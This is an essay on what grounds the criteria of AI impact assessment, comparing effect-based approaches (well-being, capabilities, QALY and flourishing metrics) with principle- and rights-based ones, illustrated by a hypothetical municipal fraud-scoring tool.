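# The value foundations of AI impact assessment: what grounds safety, privacy, fairness and accountability

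## What an AI impact assessment judges

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of what an AI system does, or may do, to people and society. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries it out before deployment, during use, or both. Assessors judge the system against criteria such as safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Canada has required its federal departments to carry out such studies since 2019, and other governments, standards bodies and companies have written their own versions. Much of this guidance concerns procedure. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists take different approaches to the harder question of why these criteria should decide whether a system is acceptable.

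### Who assesses, when, and with what result

In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) follow the International Association for Impact Assessment in defining impact assessment as a structured way to consider how a proposed action will affect people and their environment while somebody can still change or drop the plan. The reviewers collected 181 documents that were public by August 2021 and kept the 38 that gave practical guidance on assessing an AI system. Universities produced 16 of these and public bodies nine. The rest came from civil society groups, companies and standards or professional bodies.

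The 38 documents place the duty to assess mainly on the organisation that uses the system. An internal team or an outside body may do the assessment, or both may, with the internal team going first. Some of the documents list as a weakness of internal assessment that the assessors work for the organisation whose project they judge. A buyer should assess a system before deployment and, if possible, before purchase. A developer should start assessing at the beginning of the project and repeat the assessment when the system changes. The assessment usually produces a report. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) gives the typical contents: a description of the system, the risks, the measures to reduce them and a summary of the impact.

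Canada has required government departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since April 2019, as Kaye recounts in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose scoring method is public, is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off that score. The result places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. The level determines the required safeguards, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and it publishes the final results.

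Suppose a project scores 90 raw points, or 53% of the maximum. This makes it a high-impact system, because the threshold between moderate and high impact is 50%. Strong mitigation answers reduce the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is moderate. Under the instructions, departments are to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so missing information can lower the level too.

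The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on handling the risks of AI. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in December 2026. The EU AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, is a binding regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risks they pose. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a provider puts the system on the market. In the European Commission's published text, *Recital 96* lists the deployers covered as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some banks and insurers.

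The US Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices that federal agencies must have in place before they use AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump versions of these rules to the same decade of advocacy. Other organizations can use ISO/IEC 42005, a guidance standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). It covers intended and unintended uses, benefits and harms, approval, and later monitoring.

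The quality of an impact assessment is separate from the quality of the system it assesses. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a scoring rubric with one scale for how thoroughly a team has worked out who benefits and who suffers, and another for whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A team can therefore earn full marks on the first scale for studying a system that does more harm than good.

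### Criterion, ground and measure

People need to distinguish criteria, grounds and measures before they can argue about whether a system passes. A criterion is a standard for judging the system, such as fairness. Its ground is the ultimate reason it matters. A measure is a number or test used to check whether the system meets the criterion.

In a hypothetical case, a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and has enough staff to examine 500 claims closely each month. It buys a tool that scores each claim by comparing it, along with the household's bank records, water use and past addresses, with old fraud cases. Staff open a fraud check on the 500 claims with the highest scores, and payment stops during the check.

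Fairness is one criterion for this tool. A possible measure is the share of honest claimants the tool flags in each district. The ground might be that a family whose payment stops cannot cover the rent, or that a city owes its residents equal treatment. Two councillors can agree on the criterion and the measure but disagree about the ground.

People often treat the measure as if it were the criterion. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) describe a conscientious engineer who finds "fairness" in a company policy, picks a plausible fairness metric, applies it and reports the choice openly. They consider this good practice, but think it falls far short of answering the questions social scientists and ethicists have about discrimination and inequality. In their example, a small gap in a face recognition system's error rates between racial groups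 does not settle whether the police should use the system at all.

A measure can also fail to capture the value it is meant to serve. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, want to put AI principles into practice by assessing well-being. Their illustrative measures for privacy are users' awareness of which data a system collects, an index of technical protections, and a check that the developer collects only what the system needs. None of these directly measures whether anyone's life got better or worse. Their suggested measure for safety comes closer because it concerns whether people can go about daily life without fear of harm.

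Measuring an effect requires a comparison. Stahl and colleagues cite Berk's 2017 study of a parole board that had begun to receive machine-learning forecasts. Berk examined whether the forecasts changed the proportion of inmates released, the kinds of inmates released, and arrests after release. Because the forecasts were introduced gradually, Berk could compare cases decided with and without them. Stahl and colleagues expect measuring effects to be much harder when the criterion is human dignity or social justice.

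The other common mistake is to offer the criterion as its own ground. The documents that Stahl and colleagues reviewed often justify their questions by pointing to human rights, to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or to a list of ethical issues. That is a reasonable way to write a questionnaire, but the right, the regulation and the list need a ground as well.

### Three ways a criterion can relate to human lives

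Privacy in the city's fraud tool can matter in three quite different ways.

The value of privacy can be instrumental, meaning that privacy matters as a means to something else. For example, if somebody steals a city's file of bank records and addresses, a violent former partner could learn where a claimant now lives. On the instrumental view, preventing such harms is the only reason to protect privacy. If the city could collect the records without any harm ever resulting, there would be no privacy objection. An assessor who holds this view needs to estimate how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do.

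Privacy can also be constitutive, meaning that it is itself part of living well, as health and friendship are. If an official learns from a claimant's water meter how many people sleep in her flat, then on this view she has lost a part of her life that officials could not see, even if the data never leaks, her money arrives on time and she never hears of the tool. This loss does not depend on her distress, which is a bad consequence that the instrumental view already counts.

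Privacy can also matter independently of its effects on people's lives. The city owes its claimants privacy, and it wrongs them by reading their bank records without good authority, even if their lives go no worse as a result.

The constitutive and independent views agree about many cases, but they disagree when the tool does more good than harm overall. Suppose it lets the city pay honest claimants three weeks earlier, so that every household is better off overall, including those whose records the city reads. On the constitutive view, the loss of privacy is weighed against the benefit of getting rent money earlier, which may well outweigh it. On the independent view, the city still lacks a permission it needs, and benefiting the claimants does not supply it. Someone who holds the independent view can accept that a serious enough need overrides privacy, but the city has to show that need,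 and a net benefit is not enough to show it.

Fairness can matter in the same three ways. Unfair treatment may do harm, as when wrongly flagged families fall behind with the rent. Equal standing with one's neighbours may be part of a good life. Or the city may owe each claimant equal treatment even where a wrong flag does no harm. A criterion can also matter in more than one of these ways at once. Schiff and colleagues, for example, remark in a footnote that effects on the environment and on animals may matter in themselves as well as for human well-being.

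These relations affect the choice of method. Effect-based assessment judges a system by its effects on human life conditions, the circumstances in which people live, such as health, income, security, relationships and freedom to act. It works directly for instrumental criteria, and also for constitutive ones if the assessor counts privacy itself among the conditions. Principle-based assessment judges a system by whether it complies with stated principles or rights. Independent criteria require this method.

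We cannot infer the reasons behind an assessment from its form. A city may adopt a flat ban on reading bank records only because leaks are hard to predict and a ban is easy to check. Its assessment will look principle-based, although its reasons are entirely about effects. Canada's questionnaire is ambiguous in a different way. Its impact section covers rights, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy alongside health, well-being and economic interests, and adds all the points into one total. This fits the view that these things can compensate for one another, but it fits less well with the view that some of them are owed to people regardless. However, the total only sets the level of safeguards and does not permit a department to breach a right.

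### Where the practice and its criteria came from

Impact assessment goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects before they went ahead, but did not require them to choose the least harmful option. The practice later spread to privacy and human rights. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* of 2011 describe human rights impact assessments for companies. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law article reposted in 2026, cites them alongside the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy impact assessments in discussing impact statements for AI. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. Havrda and Rakova trace that proposal to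 assessment practice in environmental protection, data protection, privacy and human rights.

The environmental precedent also shows how assessments gain a new criterion. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) recounts that developers in the United States had long put harmful projects in already degraded places where disadvantaged communities lived. Public anger and lawsuits over environmental racism led to an executive order that told agencies to take environmental justice into account. Communities could then challenge an assessment as incomplete if it left the subject out. In practice, this procedural right became a right to have their interests considered, and assessors began to study harms that earlier statements had omitted. The paper concludes that the structure of accountability matters more than the prescribed contents of the report. This is a persuasive account of how environmental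 justice became a criterion, but it doesn't explain why it should be one.

The criteria for assessing AI came from different sources. Safety came from product law, which holds makers responsible for goods that injure people. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an updated research briefing, still uses the term "product safety route" for the route by which a system counts as high-risk, for instance as a safety component of a product. Privacy came from data protection law, and about half of the assessments that Stahl and colleagues reviewed refer to legal duties, most often those under the GDPR.

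Fairness came from civil rights law, which forbids employers, landlords and public bodies from disadvantaging people because of characteristics such as race or sex. It fits AI imperfectly. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts an individualised approach to discrimination with the problems that big data raises. Accountability came from public administration, where officials keep records, give reasons and hear appeals. Canada's questionnaire follows that tradition closely, with questions about audit trails, reasons for decisions and how a claimant can seek recourse.

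So the usual list combines standards from bodies of law that developed for different purposes. Product law mainly concerns injury. Administrative law largely concerns what the state owes the people it governs, even when a faulty procedure leaves them no worse off. A city that assesses its fraud tool against the whole list adopts both approaches, usually without choosing between them. The question is whether safety, privacy, fairness and accountability matter because of how AI affects people's lives or because they express duties and rights that hold regardless of its effects, and whether the answer is the same for all four.

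## The argument for judging AI by its effects on people's lives

People who would judge AI by its effects argue that safety, privacy, fairness and accountability are means to better lives, and that a system can meet all four criteria while people's lives get worse. They conclude that assessors should examine how AI affects people's lives, and use the criteria at most as evidence of those effects.

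### From criteria to lives

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the criteria are only means, which anyone who thinks a city owes its claimants privacy whatever the consequences will reject. London and Heidari (2023) offer a weaker premise that is easier to accept. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, they treat some benefit as a necessary condition for using AI responsibly, since nothing else could justify the expense or the harms that developers cannot remove. Yet they cite a 2019 count in which about half of the frameworks for ethical AI did not mention benefit. Their premise shows that assessors must consider benefits, but it doesn't show that benefits are all that matters, and London and Heidari don't think they are.

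The city's fraud tool shows how a system can meet the criteria and still make lives worse. Suppose the city used to keep paying claimants during a fraud check, but stops when it introduces the tool. The tool wrongly flags honest claimants at the same rate in every district, the records are secure, and each letter explains the decision and how to appeal. But if 400 of the 500 households checked each month are honest and wait six weeks for their rent money, some of them will lose their homes. If the city doubled the number of checks, the error rates could stay equal across districts while twice as many families went without rent money.

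Havrda and Rakova imagine a company that has adopted a full set of AI principles and is building an assistant that suggests games, stories and online content for children. The assistant could greatly help disadvantaged families, but it could also lead parents to spend less time with their children, a harm that no check on data handling would reveal. An assessor who clears each product separately can also miss the harm that products do jointly, because, as Schiff and colleagues point out, many systems together shape social and economic life over time.

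Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, finds the same gap in research and regulation. Work on "responsible AI" is usually framed around the system and its risks, even when the motive is human well-being. Fourie's main legal example is the EU AI Act, which has no mechanism for assessing a system's benefits to society alongside its risks.

The conclusion that assessors should look at a system's effects on people's lives also requires the premise that they can find out those effects about as reliably as they can check the criteria. Several of the objections are to this premise.

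### What makes a life go well

An assessor who wants to measure how AI affects people's lives has to know what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, each of which would require different data.

On the experience account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. The assessor would ask claimants about their moods, worries and enjoyment before and after the city introduced the tool. By this standard, a claimant who never learns that officials read her bank records has lost nothing. Many people find that hard to accept, for the reason Robert Nozick gave in 1974. He argued that most of us would not plug into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gave us a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

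On the desire account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. The claimant who wanted officials to stay out of her records is worse off if they look, even if she never finds out. The assessor would ask people what they want or infer it from their choices, for instance from what they would pay to avoid having their payments stopped. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, object to using willingness to pay because rich people can pay more, so their priorities count for more.

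On an objective-list account, some things, commonly including health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. An assessor would measure those things directly and would have to justify what is on the list. If privacy is on it, the claimant has lost something good for her, even if she feels no worse and does not want privacy.

Official statistics mix these approaches. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, affect (how people feel) and eudaimonia (roughly, a sense of meaning and purpose). IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics* describes Cantril's ladder, a common measure of life evaluation, as an eleven-point scale on which people place their past, present and future lives. The ladder records a person's overall judgement of her life, which is different from a mood or a list of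 satisfied desires, so an assessor cannot tell from a one-point change what has changed.

### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach as an alternative to judging countries by income. In this approach, a person's functionings are the things she is or does, such as being well fed, reading or taking part in local politics. Her capabilities are the functionings she has a real opportunity to achieve. Somebody who fasts and somebody who starves may eat equally little, but their capabilities differ because only the first could have eaten. Measuring calories would not reveal this difference.

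London and Heidari adapt Sen's notation. Let *x* be the resources a person has, *c* her own characteristics, *s* the conditions of her society and *f* a way of using the resources. Her functionings are then

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

Let *X* be the set of all bundles of resources a person can obtain, and *F* the set of all the ways she can use them. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the functionings *b* she could achieve by choosing some *x* from *X* and some *f* from *F*. Her personal and social conversion factors, *c* and *s*, determine what she can get out of a given resource, and she cannot change them at the moment of choice.

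Suppose the city puts its appeal form online. Two claimants own the same phone and receive the same link, so their resources are equal. Only one reads the city's official language easily, which is a difference in *c*. If the library that used to help people with forms has closed, that is a change in *s*. An assessor who counts resources would record that both claimants can appeal, but one who looks at *Q* would find that only one can.

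Sen declined to fix a single list of capabilities, but Nussbaum proposed ten that every person has a right to: living a life of normal length, being healthy, being safe from assault, using one's mind and imagination, forming emotional attachments, planning one's own life, belonging with other people, living with care for animals and nature, playing, and having a say over one's political and material surroundings. London and Heidari set a minimum for each of the ten. They define a person's real freedom as her options for living above all ten minimums. They also set two conditions that any interaction with an AI system must meet.

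Their first condition is that a person who had some real freedom before the interaction must still have some afterwards. If the payment stop leaves a family with no way to house themselves, the city has violated this condition, whatever the tool does for everyone else. The second condition protects people's own plans. For each of the best lives open to a person before the interaction, a life at least as good by her own considered values must remain open afterwards. A person's values may have several dimensions, such as work and family, and London and Heidari do not convert these into one score. A gain at work therefore cannot make up for a loss at home unless she herself judges that it does.

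Taken literally, the second condition would forbid the city from stopping even a fraudulent payment if the claimant's plans depended on the money. London and Heidari avoid this by saying that people are entitled to pursue any *reasonable* plan that leaves other people's basic entitlements intact. The formula has no term for this restriction, so somebody has to apply it by judgement. London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate the test.

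They also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people a weak benefit, because it adds an option that hardly affects their plans. A system that helps an older person with failing memory to plan meals and shop within her budget gives her a meaningful one. The distinction matters because almost any product gives someone a weak benefit, which a vendor can present as an improvement in people's lives.

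### Proposals for measuring the effects

The engineers' professional body IEEE (2020) publishes IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing how AI affects well-being. It is a "recommended practice", which is stronger than a guide but not mandatory. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the standard's working group, describe five activities in their paper *IEEE 7010*. An organisation works out whom the system may affect and asks those people about its effects. It chooses indicators of well-being, collects data before and after people start using the system, analyses the data to improve the system, and repeats the process.

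The indicators come from twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. The list combines all three accounts of well-being without choosing between them. A city assessing the fraud tool might track rent arrears, sleep, evictions and trust in neighbours. The standard places human rights among the indicators for government, so a breach of rights appears as a change in one of the twelve domains. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data can itself intrude on people, since an assessor may want health data or even facial expressions. When they wrote, there were no case studies of the standard in use.

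In a report from California Polytechnic State University, Jenkins and Nericcio start from capabilities instead. They add a healthy natural environment to Nussbaum's list and propose a "Human Impact Scorecard". The assessor identifies the goals of the field where the system will operate, picks the capabilities closest to those goals, and finds an established metric for each. In medicine, the capabilities might be life and bodily health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). QALYs are years of life multiplied by their quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so ten years at 0.8 count as eight QALYs.

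Their worked examples, which use invented figures, show the scorecard's uses and limits. In the first, a hospital is choosing between two systems that detect diabetic eye disease. A missed case loses two QALYs and a false alarm takes three hours of staff time. These figures are the same for both vendors, so the officer still needs each system's error rates to compare them on the scorecard. In the second, a security agency is comparing two face recognition products. Product A saves 2.1 QALYs and Product B saves 1.7, but people rate their discomfort over privacy at 7 out of 10 with A and 3 out of 10 with B. The scorecard shows this conflict, but the agency must decide how much privacy 0.4 QALYs is worth. Jenkins and Nericcio leave that step to a separate method of decision analysis.

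Their treatment of privacy also depends on a view about why privacy matters. They suggest that much of the harm of losing privacy could come from its effects on other capabilities, such as a sense of security. They accept that the scorecard may need another dimension if privacy has value in itself.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go furthest towards a single number. They score flourishing in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They multiply each score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the results to get *F*. The "Return on Flourishing" is then

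RoF = Δ*F* / *C*,

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* the resources invested. If a tool costs €2 million and average flourishing rises from 60 to 61 on a scale of 100, the return is half a point per million.

To calculate this, an assessor needs scores for everyone the system affects, weights for the six dimensions, weights for different people if losses to the worst-off are to count for more, and a full account of costs. The assessor also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Ruan and colleagues ask for that comparison in their text, but their expanded formula only subtracts flourishing before from flourishing after. Including the comparison can turn an apparent gain into a loss. If flourishing in a similar city without the tool rose from 60 to 62, the tool's estimated effect is a loss of one point, and the return is minus half a point per million.

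A ratio can also mislead by favouring cheap projects. A €1,000 leaflet that raised flourishing by a hundredth of a point would hardly change anyone's life, yet it would return ten points per million euros, twenty times what the tool appeared to return in the simple before-and-after calculation.

Ruan and colleagues count a positive return in a system's favour only if no important dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights and measures, and no feasible alternative does better. They imagine a firm that brings generative AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The project would pass an ordinary business case, but under their rules the firm has to redesign it. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a field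 trial or calibrated its weights, and they say it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose the fraud tool saves 19,500 households an hour of paperwork each month, while ten honest families lose their homes. If hours and homes are measured on one scale, enough saved hours will outweigh the lost homes. Critics of effect-based assessment find this unacceptable, however accurate the measurements are. QALYs are also added together across people. Jenkins and Nericcio point out that the total does not depend on who gets them, so a health programme may score best by serving people who are already healthier.

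One reply is to give more weight to losses suffered by badly off people. This helps, but small gains to enough people still outweigh those losses. The other reply is to set a floor that no total benefit can override, as in Ruan and colleagues' rules and London and Heidari's first condition. A floor blocks the result directly, but it needs a justification other than total benefit. If that justification is that each family has a claim to a home, the assessor has accepted something very like a right that limits what total benefit can justify.

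Someone who defends judging AI by its effects can instead say that losing a home is a worse effect than any number of lost hours. This is still an argument about people's lives, but it rules out too much if it also applies to risks. Almost any large public programme puts somebody at some small risk of serious harm, and a city that gave absolute priority to avoiding such harm could hardly do anything merely useful. The city therefore has to allow some risk of serious harm and decide how much. I think effect-based assessment can handle distribution only by adding a judgement about what people may be asked to bear for one another.

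### Who decides what is good for someone

People get used to bad circumstances. A claimant who has never had a fair hearing from the city may rate her life at seven out of ten and see nothing wrong with the tool. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and it undermines both the experience account and the desire account. Jenkins and Nericcio cite high life ratings in some war-torn or despotic countries as evidence, but the ratings alone are weak evidence because people there may have strong families and friendships that justify a high score. Still, the possibility that people have adapted to bad circumstances makes satisfaction surveys unsafe as the only measure.

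The usual reply is to measure people's capabilities, which don't shrink when their hopes do. London and Heidari's framework shows why this measurement has to include a fixed minimum. The framework's first condition sets such a minimum for everyone. The second relies on each person's considered values, which it takes as given, so it could allow someone who has stopped hoping for anything better to lose many options. Only the first condition would protect her.

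That reply can seem paternalistic, because experts draw up a list and tell a contented person that her life is going badly. Defenders answer that capabilities are opportunities nobody has to take up, so a person who could rest but works long hours because she loves her job is not deprived. London and Heidari allow interference with a competent adult's choice only under narrow conditions. The helper must know what the person would choose by her own values, the person must be missing a relevant fact, there must be no way to tell her in time, and the interference must not burden her more than the mistake would. These conditions allow someone to pull a distracted friend off the wrong train, but not to install a monitor in the home of an older woman who values her privacy above her safety.

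The answer is hard to apply in measurement because assessors can observe what people do but rarely what they have the opportunity to do. Jenkins and Nericcio discuss teenagers who remain free to meet their friends but do so less as social media spreads, and would count a lasting fall in such activity as a loss of capability. This may well be right in cases of loneliness, but the same method would treat a freely chosen quiet life as a deprivation. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking people why they stopped, but this makes the assessment depend again on their own judgement, which may have adapted to their circumstances.

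### What nobody can foresee, and what would have happened anyway

An assessment before deployment has to forecast effects, and people have a poor record of predicting how others will use a technology. Jenkins and Nericcio describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which developers can easily change a technology early on but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Jenkins and Nericcio hope that averages over large populations will make forecasts more reliable. Averages do help with differences between individuals, since past cases may show that about one in twenty families will fall behind with the rent even if nobody can say which ones. But they don't help when a system changes something for everyone at once, such as how much people trust the city.

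Repeated assessment is a better reply. The city can start with one district, watch for arrears and stop if they rise. It can also prefer designs that are easy to reverse. These steps limit the damage from effects that show up quickly and locally, but not from effects that are slow or widely spread.

Measuring effects after deployment is also hard, because the assessor needs to know what would have happened without the system. Suppose, this time, that the city always stopped payments during checks, and that staff used to pick 500 claims a month by hand, 450 of them honest. With the tool, 400 are honest. The tool therefore spares 50 honest families a month, although 400 families can truthfully say that it cost them their rent money. An assessor who counted only the harm to flagged households would condemn the tool even though it had reduced that harm.

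Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to link changes in well-being to one product, but argue that this is a reason to improve the methods. Among existing methods, Havrda and Rakova list randomised trials and several ways of comparing similar groups when randomisation is impossible. Ruan and colleagues suggest introducing a system in one business unit after another over twelve months, so that the later units serve as a comparison. Such designs have produced usable evidence in trials of AI, but they require some people to go without the system for a while. When a product reaches almost everyone at the same time, there is no such group to compare.

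### Principles as rules for producing good effects

These difficulties lead many people who care only about effects to defend principles. A hospital that wants fewer infections checks whether its staff wash their hands, because it can seldom trace one patient's infection to one nurse. Similarly, a city might do more good by following a rule against reading bank records without specific authority than by estimating the harm each time, because the people making the estimate would often be the ones who want the records.

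This reply shows that the original argument is incomplete. Even if the criteria are only means to an end, assessors may have reason to measure them instead of the end, because they can be easier to check and harder to manipulate.

Defenders disagree about what to do when breaking a rule would clearly do more good. Some treat rules as practical guides and would break the rule then. Rule consequentialists would normally keep it, because they hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best effects. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this rule worship. If the whole point of a rule is its good effects, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would do more good. The best reply is that officials who think they have found an exception are often wrong, and that claimants cannot rely on a rule the city keeps reconsidering.

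Whether a particular principle produces good effects is a factual question. Infection rates can show whether hand-washing works. For most AI principles, a city would need to compare outcomes for people where organisations follow the principles with outcomes where they don't. Until it has that evidence, its confidence that the rules improve lives is based on experience from other fields and plausible reasoning about incentives.

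## The argument for judging AI by principles and rights

Consequentialists defend a rule against reading bank records because they think it produces good results. Many people object that claimants already have a claim on the city, so an assessor should check whether the fraud tool respects that claim before asking how much good the tool does. Human rights lawyers and contractualists each explain where such claims come from. Principlists, from whom AI ethics has borrowed most, deliberately leave that question open.

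### Principles that rival theories can share

In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, had shown how little medicine's traditional ethics protected people. Their approach, called principlism, has four principles: respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions), nonmaleficence (not harming them), beneficence (doing them good) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly).

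None of the four principles is absolute. A doctor first specifies a principle by narrowing it to an instruction. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not operate on a competent adult without her informed consent". If two specified principles still conflict, the doctor balances them by judging which matters more in that case.

This method appeals because people can use it together without sharing a moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian on a hospital committee can both vote for informed consent, the utilitarian because patients usually know what is good for them and the Kantian because doctors must not treat patients as mere tools. Shea (2020) notes in *Forty Years of the Four Principles* that Beauchamp and Childress stay neutral between the main families of ethical theory. A council can therefore adopt a privacy principle without first agreeing on a moral theory. But because principlism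 is neutral, the council cannot use it to decide whether privacy matters for its effects or in itself, and the utilitarian and the Kantian may disagree when a breach of privacy would clearly do good.

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, applied the four principles of medical ethics to AI. They examined six prominent statements of AI ethics, which together contained 47 principles, and found that most fitted under the original four. Privacy, for example, went under nonmaleficence. The exception was that all six statements also demanded that people be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them. They therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

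Floridi and Cowls argue that without explicability nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm, make an informed choice to delegate a decision to it, or know whom to hold responsible when it goes wrong. This defence makes explicability a means to the other four principles. They also warn that the six documents often use similar words for different things, and that all of them came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. The overlap between the documents is therefore weak evidence that everyone agrees.

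*AI Human Impact* (Brusseau, 2020) proposes a rating scheme for investors in AI companies that, unlike most lists of principles, records why each item is there. It puts autonomy, dignity and privacy under personal freedom, which it links to libertarianism. Fairness, solidarity and sustainability come under social well-being, which it links to utilitarianism, and performance, safety and accountability come under technical trustworthiness. An analyst scores each of the nine principles from 0 to 2, doubles the three freedom scores, and divides the total by 2.4 to get a mark out of ten.

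Adding up scores does not fit the principles the scores are based on. Brusseau discusses chatbots that pose as humans to comfort depressed elderly patients. He grants that the deception would probably reduce depression, but says it treats patients as unable to manage their own treatment, so the dignity score must be bad. If the company scored 0 for dignity and full marks for everything else, it would still have 20 of the 24 points, or 8.3 out of ten. Brusseau takes his idea of dignity from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Good marks for sustainability don't make such treatment acceptable, and a prohibition can't be expressed as a number of points, even if dignity is given double weight or more.

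### The charge that principlism is a checklist

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) sets out their case and the replies. They argued that a principle in a moral theory is shorthand for the theory, so someone unsure how to apply Mill's principle of utility can go back to utilitarianism for an answer. Beauchamp and Childress took ideas from Mill, Kant and Rawls without the theories, so in their critics' view their principles are only chapter headings. Their principle of justice, for example, recommends fair distribution without saying which distributions are fair. A city's assessor who followed it would know to ask who gets wrongly flagged, but not how many wrong flags are too many.

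Beauchamp and Childress accept much of this description, agreeing that the principles are little more than a classification scheme until people interpret and specify them. But they reply that nobody starts from the bare principles. A doctor also brings moral intuitions, widely shared norms, the law and the rules of her profession, and she adjusts all of these until they fit together. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium.

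Annoni thinks this explains where the principles get their content but not why the result has any authority. A doctor who decides that respect for autonomy allows her to withhold a diagnosis is judging her own case. When a professional body decides what a principle means, it may favour its members. The worry is more serious when a software vendor decides what "fair" means for a product it wants to sell.

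Gert instead proposed a procedure for being impartial. A person describes the case in terms that everyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everybody knew that people were allowed to act this way. For the fraud tool, the question is whether people would accept a public rule that lets a city stop a household's rent money because of a score, before anyone has examined the claim. To answer, they would need to know how often this would happen and how it would affect the families. Gert also accepted that impartial people will sometimes disagree, so even a full theory leaves some cases open.

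Clouser and Gert also objected that beneficence and respect for autonomy mix moral rules, such as not deceiving people, with moral ideals, such as relieving suffering, which morality encourages but does not generally require. Beauchamp and Childress replied that morality sometimes requires us to help others, and they quoted Gert's own admission that you must help a child who collapses in your arms. Annoni adds that health workers have positive duties because of their role. That is a good answer for medicine, but it is harder to apply to AI, because few developers have a comparable role.

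Critics also question whether the principles are as universal as Beauchamp and Childress suppose. In the collection that Shea introduces, Griffin Trotter argues that many of their norms come from modern Western liberalism. *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) argues that other critics, who deny that a common morality exists, misunderstand the position and offer worse alternatives. Trotter's challenge is narrower because he accepts that a common morality exists but thinks it contains much less. A city's general norm against harming people could be shared worldwide even if its rules on consent had only local support.

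### Principles without a profession

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that relying on principles works in medicine because of institutions that AI lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer to employers and shareholders, and owe nobody the priority that doctors owe patients. Medicine also has a long record of hard cases, committees that turn principles into working rules, and boards that can take away a doctor's licence. A software engineer expelled from her professional society can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code of ethics had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of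 their culture and enforced them.

Mittelstadt also argues that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Philosophers call "fairness" an essentially contested concept, one that people interpret differently because of their political and moral beliefs. One councillor may think fairness means giving every claim the same scrutiny, while another may think it means taking more care with families who have no savings. Both can sign a statement in favour of fairness, but their agreement does not justify either rule. Mittelstadt concludes that each step from a principle to a practical requirement needs its own justification.

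Mittelstadt's evidence about institutions does not show that the principles are wrong, since developers still have a duty even if they ignore it. The argument about contested concepts is a stronger objection to principlism, whose main attraction was agreement on the principles.

Others have tried to supply the missing methods. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors use a company's declared principles as their standard and investigate, before launch, how a system might fail to meet them. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) turns principles into survey questions, uses the answers to grade a system's likely impact, and attaches practical recommendations to each grade. It criticises an earlier labelling scheme for describing compliance without setting any minimum. These methods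 would help a company that already wants to follow its principles, but they don't give a reluctant company a reason to do so.

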